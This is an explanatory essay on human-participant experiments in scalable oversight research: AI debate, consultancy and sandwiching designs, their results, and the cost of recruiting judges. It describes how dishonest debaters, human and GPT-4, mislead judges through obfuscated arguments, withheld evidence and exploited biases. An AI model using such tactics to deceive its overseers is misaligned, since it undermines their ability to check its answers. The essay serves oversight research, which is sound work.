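# Human-participant experiments as a bottleneck in scalable oversight research

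## What these experiments test and why they use people

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided, and the term also covers the methods proposed for solving it. Developers train language models partly by having people score or compare a model's answers, then pushing the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a true answer from a false one. When they can't, training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

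Several of the proposed methods give the supervisor help from AI systems. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. A laboratory can generate hundreds of debate transcripts in an afternoon without any human participants, but the case for debate depends on whether people who read a transcript are more likely to reach the right answer than people who don't. Testing this means recruiting people, showing them the debates and counting how often they answer correctly, which is slow and expensive.

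### What the judge sees

A protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge gets help from AI systems before deciding. The judge, usually a person but in some studies a model, gives the final verdict on a question. A judgment is one judge's verdict on one question, and most studies count judgments.

Suppose a judge who has not read a forty-page lease must decide whether it lets the tenant leave early without a penalty. Clause 14 lets the tenant leave after six months. Clause 31 withdraws that right for furnished flats. A schedule at the back lists this flat as unfurnished, so the correct answer is yes. With no protocol, the judge sees only the question and the two possible answers, and has to guess.

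Under debate, one debater argues for yes and quotes clause 14. The other argues for no, quotes clause 31, and adds that a flat with a fitted kitchen counts as furnished. The first debater replies by quoting the schedule. The judge sees both arguments and all three quotations before deciding.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. The experimenters assign the correct answer half of the time. If the adviser is assigned yes, the judge sees clause 14 and a sound argument. If the adviser is assigned no, the judge sees clause 31 and the remark about the fitted kitchen, and the schedule comes up only if the judge thinks to ask about it.

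The coin toss is needed because a judge could simply agree with an adviser who was always right, which would make consultancy a useless baseline. It also gives the judge the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, with one knowledgeable source that the judge cannot trust. They doubled the adviser's word and quotation limits so that a round of consultancy contains as much argument as a round of debate. Any difference in accuracy should then come from the presence of an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is similar, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

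### The claim that theory leaves to experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, described the game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and developers would train both by having a model play against itself, much as they train systems to play Go. After training, they could skip the debate and use the opening answer. The game matters for the incentive it creates during training, and that incentive is only as good as the judge's verdicts.

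The argument for the power of debate comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this argument, the judge is a fast algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no and never makes mistakes. On its own, $H$ can settle only the questions it can compute directly. If a model may supply a supporting argument $x$ for its answer to a question $q$, then $H$ can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which means that there is an argument $H$ accepts. If an opponent may then reply with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means that there is an argument that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve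 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes is one of their examples. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition along the way and test that number, rather than count all the primes.

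Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem models the judge, $H$, as limited but free of error, and the debaters as having unlimited computing power. Real judges make errors, and for them they instead claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

They also give reasons why it might not hold. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Since a debate follows one line of argument and ignores the rest, the honest debater may end up relying on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. For example, a judge who once lost a deposit may be sure that no landlord lets a tenant out early, whatever clause 14 says. The judge may also not understand the dispute. Debaters might narrow a proof thousands of pages long down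 to one small inference, but that inference could still be full of terms the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues thought people might be able to check its logic anyway, but left the question open. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. Each of these remedies is a further hypothesis about people and needs its own trial.

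Theoretical work since then has mostly not addressed how well people judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early formal treatment, allows for debates in which a compelling lie defeats the correct answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof does not address how well a person would read those bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a yes or no whenever the protocol queries it, so its proofs do not cover the quality of real people's answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also use an oracle in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, but they warn that the framing of truthful evidence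 can shape how a person interprets it, and that a guarantee of correct verdicts does not rule this out.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to set out the full argument a developer would need to show that a debate-trained system is safe. One of its key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that judges' verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually face. The researchers reason that random mistakes should average out over training, so the danger lies in systematic ones, where a certain kind of false claim keeps winning because it exploits a bias many people share. They expect this assumption to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they suggest gathering evidence from trial debates, which are experiments with human participants.

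### Starting before the machines were ready

In 2018 no model could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, but Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers did not need to wait for one. Much of the uncertainty was about the judge, and people could already fill that role. Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters too. An experiment with two human debaters and a human judge needs no machine learning, so a social scientist could run it. The design resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a person stands in for a machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were people.

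Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge who has a bias but drops it once somebody points it out should reach better answers with debate than alone. A judge who accepts whatever fits the bias would reach worse ones, because debaters who train against that judge learn to supply arguments that fit it. On this view, debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and nobody knew whether people were above it. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition, and it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

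In their formulation, an experiment tests whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Testing the winning strategy makes the work much harder, because an experimenter who picks debaters at random might find that honesty wins only because the liars lacked practice. The debaters therefore have to train before the experimenter can learn much from the judges' verdicts. Even then, there may be a better lie that no one in the study found.

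The debaters need an advantage over the judge, even though all three are ordinary people. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information instead of finding debaters who think better. The experimenter creates this information asymmetry by showing the debaters something the judge can't see. In their example, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Those pixels are the only part of the debate that can't be a lie. The experimenter has to assign sides at random so that one debater must lie, because debaters who chose their own sides might both prefer to be honest.

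Even this simple game can go wrong, because the judge could ask each debater to spend fifteen seconds listing details of the picture, which would probably trip up a human liar but not an AI system. Irving and Askell wanted to remove such "tells", and one way is to show judges a finished transcript instead of a live exchange. When they tried this informally, with specialists debating a computer science problem, the layperson misunderstood the question, and the honest debater couldn't notice and correct the mistake. A theorem about debate would not have revealed this problem. In the next version, they let one judge ask questions throughout and then showed the transcript to others.

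Irving and Askell acknowledged that it is a lot to ask of an experiment with humans to predict how well debate will work with AI. They worried mainly that a method would succeed in a human study and later fail, for instance because human debaters are worse at lying than a trained model. They trusted relative findings, such as one debate format reliably beating another, more than a finding that debate works. They also thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success, since they expected the problem to get harder as AI systems improve.

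Part of their case for using people no longer holds. Michael and colleagues already used GPT-4 as a debater in 2023, alongside human debaters, and models have improved a lot since then. Researchers no longer need human debaters to run a debate, although they may still be useful as skilled liars. The reason for using human judges hasn't changed, because the open question was about human judges.

### Sandwiching

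By 2021, language models had enough knowledge to prompt a different experiment. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) started from health advice. The language model GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it answered as one of them would. This raised the question of how someone who knows less medicine than the model could get its best advice and know they had succeeded.

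Her proposal, sandwiching, places the model between non-experts, who know less about the task than the model does, and experts, who know more. The researchers look for a way to help the non-experts reach the judgments that the experts would have reached, then compare the results with the experts' judgments. Cotra suggested having people who can't program oversee a model that writes code, or having people who speak only English and have at most a dictionary oversee a translation into French. The help could come from models that explain technical terms or summarise papers, from splitting the problem among many people, or from debate. In the lease example, the tenant is the non-expert, a property lawyer is the expert, and the model's knowledge falls somewhere between theirs.

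The lawyer must not take part until the end. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed a strict version of this rule, with no expert involvement in training and no expert data. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) kept the same division of labour when it turned the proposal into a research design. The rule exists because the non-experts stand in for everyone at a future time when a model outperforms the best specialists and people can no longer turn to an expert for help.

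Sandwiching and hidden-text debates overlap, and Michael and colleagues describe their design as a variant of sandwiching. But the judge's ignorance differs between the two. A judge who hasn't seen the lease could clear everything up by reading it, but reading it isn't enough for someone who doesn't understand property law. That person is closer to the position of someone supervising a system that is better at reasoning. This is a reason to want both kinds of experiment, and to be wary of assuming that a result from one applies to the other.

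Cotra hoped that a technique that works in several fields, and for non-experts at several levels of ability, would have no particular reason to stop working when the model becomes slightly better than the best humans. That is an extrapolation, and one reader of the post was doubtful about the earlier step of getting a technique to work for non-experts. The reader wrote that business owners have relied for centuries on lawyers who know the law but not what the owner wants, and that an owner who also knows contract law still usually ends up with a better contract. This is a fair warning that success is not the default, but few business owners get to watch two rival lawyers argue over each clause, so the comparison leaves open whether a better protocol would close the gap.

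### Four constraints

These experiments are slow because each change to the task can mean finding or retraining debaters and then waiting for people to work through the new debates. Suitable people are scarce, since judges must reason carefully but not know the subject, while debaters must know it well and lie about it convincingly. Each task needs a correct answer that the experimenters know and the judge can't work out alone, along with a wrong answer plausible enough to defend. Researchers also want to compare many versions of a protocol, and each comparison needs enough questions, judges and debaters to tell a real difference from chance.

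Irving and colleagues anticipated the expense of using human judges in 2018. They suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdict and letting it decide most debates, an early form of the simulated judge. They proposed testing the model by showing the same debates to it and to people.

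## How long one study takes, from pilot to result

Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to a result. They ran the pilots in autumn 2022 and collected data from February to August 2023. The 19 participants, who acted as both debaters and judges, were twelve undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions, about 14 a week.

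Time spent debating doesn't explain such a low rate. A debate between people took roughly two person-hours in total, so even if every session had taken that long, a week's sessions would have added up to less than one person's full-time week. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this and related work, Bowman (2023) recalled the students coming in for several hours a week over several months. Much of that time went into reading, training and waiting rather than debating. The debate rules also had a longer history than the study itself.

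### Earlier attempts

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes an OpenAI project that tested the original debate game with human debaters and judges, mostly on short physics puzzles with counterintuitive answers. The team first planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy statistically. It dropped this plan, partly because the debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. It then aimed for a protocol under which judges would be right more than 90% of the time. A handful of debates can show that a set of rules falls well short of 90%, so the team could revise the rules much faster.

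The team revised the rules in response to dishonest debaters' tactics. When these debaters dodged questions, the team made both sides state separate claims and devoted the next round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters could then say something vague and later choose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added cross-examination. This lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when the debater made the statement and doesn't know where the debate went next. A debater could also keep steering back to the same question, so the team began deducting points for choosing the next topic.

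Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a computer can show to have prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest debater's proof must also contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, but as far as they could tell, they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. They thought that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be better for the next step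 than more human experiments.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University did make the statistical comparison, on a different task. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers read each story and wrote a short argument for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one, with quotations attached. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. In about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had singled out the wrong answer as plausible. On these questions, adding the quotations to the story raised the workers' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%).

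The time limit was an obvious possible explanation, but accuracy had been almost the same in pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Another possible explanation was that the writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more than one turn.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that suggestion. The researchers could reuse the stories, questions and first arguments, but they had to hire people to write rebuttals, find new judges, and run a pilot to learn how long the judges needed. Based on the pilot, they allowed five minutes per judgment. The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining, some because they didn't like to seem indecisive. The researchers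 changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid off for anyone less than 75% sure, up from 60%.

The change in bonuses split the results in two. Under the old bonuses, judges who had read arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, against 74.8% for judges who had seen only the story and quotations. Under the new bonuses, the figures fell to 64.7% and 66.7% because judges abstained far more often. When judges did answer, the arguments made no significant difference to their accuracy. Bowman (2022) had posted the one-turn result in April, in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, and the two-turn paper appeared in October. He described the second experiment, which added a single turn, as "a quick follow-up study".

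### Settling the rules

The design that Michael and colleagues piloted that autumn differed from the earlier ones in several ways. The judge could no longer skim the story and saw only what the debaters quoted. The judge could also question the debaters and decide when the debate ended. The researchers list all of these changes as possible reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish's team did not, but their experiment can't show which ones mattered. Testing each change separately would have been more informative but would have taken several studies of this length.

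The researchers first played all the parts themselves and then held trials with members of the debate team. They had debaters make their opening statements simultaneously because the first speaker can frame the question, and a dishonest second speaker can build a story around what the honest one has said. The debaters then took turns, which made the argument easier to follow.

They also tried leaving the judge out until the end. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point, so they argued it again. Judges had basic confusions that nobody corrected. Honest debaters tended to stop too soon, perhaps because the answer seemed obvious to people who had read the story. Irving and Askell had the same problem when they showed a layperson a finished transcript. The new protocol therefore gave the judge a turn in every round. This probably made the debates better, but each judgment took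 more work. A judge whose questions shape the debate needs a separate debate, whereas Parrish's team could show one pair of arguments to three workers.

At the end of a session the judge received a score of

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge put on the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50–50 at the outset and stops there scores −1. Putting 95% on the right answer costs only 0.07 points, while putting 95% on the wrong one costs 4.32, before any charge for extra rounds. The best policy is to report what one actually believes. A judge who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right can expect −0.88 by saying so, and −1.35 by claiming to be 95% sure.

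The scoring formula deducts 0.05 for each extra round because debaters with unlimited time could end up quoting the whole story. The researchers kept the deduction small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if another round raised that to 92%. Judges still often stopped too early. They were paid by the hour regardless of their scores, which counted only towards a leaderboard. The researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing, which the formula didn't account for.

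### Seven months of sessions

No existing software could run this game the way the researchers wanted, so they built a platform. It showed the judge the transcript and arranged the quotations in the order they appear in the story. It also recorded the judge's probabilities and displayed the score that would result if each answer were correct. The researchers later said they added parts of the experiment late partly because engineering time was limited.

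Before arguing, each debater had to read a story, which Bowman said takes between 20 and 45 minutes. Turns were limited to 750 characters, with up to 250 of them quoted, but after the openings each debater had to wait for the other, and the judge had to wait for both. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the platform held back the first speech until the second was ready, in case the delay revealed who was lying.

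Participants could log in whenever they liked, so the team asked debaters to work during set hours each week to keep replies quick. This didn't always work. In one debate that Michael and colleagues printed, about a spy who sells guns, the judge wrongly complained that one debater's evidence hadn't mentioned arms. The judge's next turn began with an apology: "not sure where I was mentally last week". About a week had evidently passed between two turns of a debate that takes a few minutes to read.

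Each person could judge only one question per story, because quotations from one debate might reveal the answer to another question. Typically two or three people read a story and debated it, and the others judged one question each. There were just under three human debates per story on average, so that condition alone used more than fifty stories.

The same precaution slowed training. Judges learned the right answer as soon as a debate ended, and everyone filled in a long form about matters such as the quality of the evidence and the soundness of the judge's reasoning. But the group could not discuss a story until every debate on it was over. They then reviewed the debates that had gone wrong and swapped advice in regular feedback sessions. One piece of advice was that a judge facing a single consultant should ask for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Another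 was that a judge could ask an AI debater to summarise the whole story, because the summary might reveal the answer the debater was supposed to argue against.

### What the sessions showed

Michael and colleagues ended up with four conditions of unequal size, which had started at different times.

| Condition | Began in 2023 | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
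| Human debate | February | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | June | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | July | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | July | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if the two protocols were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. That is weak evidence for a year's work, given how few judgments there were. The 84% accuracy is closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers used the debaters' ratings of the questions to estimate that maximum at about 92.5%.

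Judges did less well by score than by accuracy. The average judge scored better than −1, the score for answering 50–50 at the start, only in human debate. In the other settings, the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what judges had learned. Judges were overconfident even in human debate, where those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

The researchers found no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. This is weak evidence about debate, because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, and an opponent who exposes lies helps less when the judge can already spot them. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

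The researchers then hand-tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often giving one session several tags. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a failure that an opposing debater should prevent. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held. The accuracy figures imply only about 24 failed debates and 25 failed consultancies, so 46% is about eleven debates.

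Michael and colleagues find the neglected evidence encouraging, since more skilled debaters should neglect less of it. But more skilled debaters should also lie better. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how far their dishonest debaters fell short. That would require thinking of a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have refuted it.

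### A design that changed while the data came in

The team developed consultancy in June, four months into data collection, and added AI debaters in July. The participants also changed as students' availability shifted between spring and summer. The human debates therefore took place over a longer period, and with a different mix of people, than the consultancies they were compared with.

It's hard to say which protocol this favoured. By June many of the judges had months of practice, which should have helped them in consultancies. But they had practised judging debates, and consultancy requires different habits, such as pressing one evasive person for evidence. When the regular feedback sessions started, participants were already experienced with human debate but were still learning the other three conditions.

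The researchers later checked whether debates about the same story tended to turn out alike, which would suggest that a few easy or difficult stories had driven the result. They found little sign of this. In human debate, the variance of the outcomes averaged 0.15 within stories and was 0.13 overall. If the story had strongly influenced the outcome, the variance within stories would have been much lower.

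Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges, and for a judge being better in one condition than in another. Judges differed widely, and the two best were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. In this model, the gap between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). The model did not adjust for the debaters or the date, so stronger debaters in one condition, or practice over the months, could still explain part of the gap. Assigning people at random to all four conditions from the start would have avoided most of this problem. The researchers attribute the uneven design to limited engineering capacity, the availability of participants and their own lack of foresight.

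Follow-up work that trained models both to debate and to judge introduced further versions of consultancy, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by a member of the team. Adding a baseline to an experiment with a model as judge means running more sessions on a computer, whereas the human study would have needed more stories and more hours from people who also had exams and summer jobs.

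### The price of a late correction

A third of the failed debates ended too early. In 25% the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. As an easy remedy, Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

To test the new rule, the researchers would need to run new debates, because the judges have already seen the answers to the old ones. That would require stories new to those judges, debaters to read them, and new sessions. At the study's average rate, another 154 human debates would take eleven weeks. A fair test would also need a comparison group using the old rule over the same period, because judges improve with practice, and that would double the time.

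It is also unclear whether the remedy would work. Bowman wrote on a slide for his 2023 talk that, after such an intensive effort, there might not be many easy ways left to raise accuracy on QuALITY. The error tags suggest that there are, but they record what went wrong in a debate and can't show that an extra round would have fixed it, since a judge who overlooked a clear argument once might do so again.

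Pilots can catch some problems before they take up this much time. The same university group later asked people who couldn't program to judge arguments between language models about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots of twenty sessions each. The five judges had already worked on another debate experiment and needed little instruction. In each pilot, they were right in eight of ten debates. They were also right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. Since the dishonest consultants fooled almost nobody, the setup couldn't test whether debate protects a judge from being fooled, and the group dropped it. At the pace of the 2023 study, the forty sessions needed to show this would take about three weeks.

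Michael and colleagues expected that researchers could try out new protocols much faster once AI systems could debate well. A model doesn't need half an hour to read a story or a fixed time each week to reply. The judge is harder to speed up, because in the 2023 AI sessions a person still had to read and respond for about four rounds, and could do so only once per story.

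## Finding, screening and paying judges

Michael and colleagues needed seven months to run 413 sessions, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues collected 400 judgments within 14 days for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in research for pay. Each participant read one finished debate about a detective mystery and said which of two suspects was guilty. Nobody had to wait for a debater to reply, and hundreds of people could work at the same time.

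Recruiting this way only suits questions that a stranger can judge in 15 minutes. Some experiments need judges who hold a particular belief or have practised the protocol, so researchers have to build a panel of people who will come back. Others need specialists, either to act as judges or to supply the answers that researchers check the judges against. Specialists usually cost several times as much per hour as crowd workers, and many turn the work down.

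### Crowd workers

Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. They accepted anyone who was fluent in English and had a 100% approval rate on Prolific. The participants lived in 35 countries and had a median age of 30.

Most of the screening happened inside the task. Participants got two tries at a question about what they were supposed to do, and those who failed both could not continue and received no pay. During the debate, a countdown on each speech stopped people from clicking straight through. After giving a verdict, participants had to say what had happened in the story. The researchers opened the study in four stages, beginning with 20 people, to catch problems before paying for the rest.

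Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 31. Two had failed the easy question about the story (for one mystery, the right answer was that a valuable necklace went missing). The other 29 had read faster than 400 words a minute, roughly the top of the normal range for silent reading. The plan the researchers had publicly registered beforehand didn't include this limit. The limit is sensible, but without it the study would have kept 398 people instead of 369.

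Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used Prolific and lost a larger share of their participants. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. They also wanted roughly equal numbers of people who started with a true belief about the topic and people who started with a false one, so they randomly removed people from groups that were too large.

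Average pay in that study ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across conditions. Carro and colleagues changed the rates as they learned how long the tasks took, and to encourage people to arrive on time for group discussions. In these discussions, two to four judges talked in a chat room while a researcher coordinated, so everyone had to be online at once. Crowd workers are quick to recruit partly because they can do the task whenever they like, which live discussion doesn't allow.

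Recruitment can be faster still. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people set limits on an AI assistant, collected 121 complete submissions in two days through another service, UserTesting, and kept 113. It paid $10 for about 11 minutes, roughly three times Liu and colleagues' hourly rate. One of the three groups had too few participants, so the researchers recruited more people for that group alone. This is easy when recruitment takes a day or two, but people who join later may differ from those randomly assigned at the start, so the researchers also reported the results for the original participants separately.

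### Judges who come back

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, needed judges with firm views about COVID-19, half who agreed with mainstream science and half who were sceptical of it. Prolific had 39,736 eligible members. The researchers surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and ended up with 68 judges.

The researchers chose the 158 for clear, consistent answers and demographic balance as well as for their beliefs, then dropped people who had rushed or written little. This left 34 mainstream and 34 sceptical judges, all unusually willing to explain themselves. Such sceptics may respond to arguments differently from sceptics in general.

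The 68 judges completed 448 usable consultancies. The researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully, who completed 448 usable debates. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Keeping the best judges is a sensible way to get good data, but it made the debate judges a more careful and more experienced group than the consultancy judges. Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate. Before the judges saw any arguments, their answers were about equally accurate in the two conditions (63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy), so the 51 didn't know much more about COVID-19 than the full group. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, which would have raised their accuracy under either protocol.

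The screening survey cost $1,973.33, or $29 for each judge on the panel. The people surveyed received $1,480 of this, and the rest was Prolific's fee, which was a third of their pay. An 11-minute session paid at the survey's rate of about $16 an hour would cost $3.90 including the fee. If each judge had done only one session, screening would have cost more than seven times as much as the sessions themselves. But the panel completed 896 usable sessions, so screening added only $2.20 to the cost of each.

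Reusing judges avoids repeated screening and training, as it did in the New York University code pilots. But thirteen verdicts from one person are weaker evidence about people in general than one verdict from each of thirteen people. Panels also lose members over time, as Michael and colleagues' panel did.

### Specialists

Researchers mean very different things by an expert, and their pay varies accordingly. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, hired 92 "domain experts" on Prolific at an average of $14 an hour, less than Liu and colleagues paid people to read about missing necklaces. Prolific's filters limited the work to people with graduate degrees in health subjects or in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On average, these experts had also completed about 2,500 earlier Prolific tasks. Someone with a master's degree in nursing may be well able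 to check a simple medical claim, but is not necessarily the right person to settle a dispute between two models about how a protein folds.

Researchers can hire working professionals through freelance marketplaces. For *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), eight professional recruiters hired through Upwork compared job candidates' profiles for $25 to $50 an hour, or $3,079 in total. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on biology tasks that matter for biosecurity, had stricter requirements for its human participants, who needed at least two years of Python programming and a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent experience. The researchers checked their CVs and paid $200 for each finished task, which came to $40 an hour for anyone who used the full five hours allowed.

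*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind to set a human standard for designing AI experiments. It valued their time at $119 an hour. Each expert first spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field. An attempt at one task cost $9,123 on average, mostly for the expert's time. One attempt by each of the 24 experts would have cost about $219,000 in total.

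A doctorate in the wrong subject doesn't help much. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments. About three quarters of its human participants had doctorates, but the researchers still matched each person to questions in their subfield, so that a low score would reflect the difficulty of the question rather than unfamiliarity with the subject. Matching splits an already small group, so a study that covers several sciences may have only a handful of people who can answer any one question.

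Sandwiching experiments also need non-experts who know something about the subject but not too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes recruiting such people to test whether an unreleased model would help non-specialists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks more than the internet does. The researchers set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. They invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media, and over 2,000 registered. After vetting every registrant by hand, they had 527 usable teams.

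Skilled people often decline to take part. For *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers wanted to observe professional developers working with AI coding agents. They invited only employees of their own company who had recently contributed to the code, and 26 of them still declined or ignored the invitation. Some teams end up taking part in their own experiments. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI agents help people reproduce published results, in which all five participants were coauthors of the paper. Coauthors know which result the team hopes for, and they can't be blinded to whether they are working with an agent. As a partial remedy, the researchers published detailed session logs. Michael and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since only some of their participants belonged to the research team.

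For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, all of whom had run or were running trials of how access to AI changes human performance. The median trial had 110 participants. In most of the trials, researchers recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

Some professionals have recently become unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR had paid $150 an hour in an earlier trial. The new trial, which began in August 2025, paid $50 an hour and had 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial.

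A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected AI to save them more time, although the pay cut probably contributed. AI would probably have made the most difference for the missing people and tasks, so METR considers its estimate of the time saved unreliable.

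An oversight experiment is less exposed to this in one respect, because the researchers choose the questions and judges can't withhold any. But it usually needs one condition where people work unaided and another where they use only the help the protocol provides. If the specialists who rely most on AI refuse these terms, those who remain may be less used to working with AI than the people who would supervise it in practice.

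Specialists who accept the terms still need enough time and the right tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how long the human participants had and what resources they could use, because poor conditions can make people look less able than they are, and the model more dangerous by comparison. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for more rigorous human baselines in model evaluations and offers a reporting checklist. In a test of debate, an artificially low score for unaided judges would make debate look more helpful than it is.

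### What 400 judgments cost

The cost of a study with human judges is roughly

$$C = (1+f)\left[\,n s + \frac{N}{k}\,(w t + b)\right] + h v$$

where $n$ is the number of people screened and $s$ the pay for screening one of them. $N$ is the number of usable judgments the researchers want, and $k$ is the share of paid judgments that survive the exclusions. Judges earn $w$ an hour, take $t$ hours per judgment and receive an average bonus of $b$. The platform's fee is a fraction $f$ of everything it pays out, and the researchers' own staff spend $h$ hours on the study at a cost of $v$ an hour.

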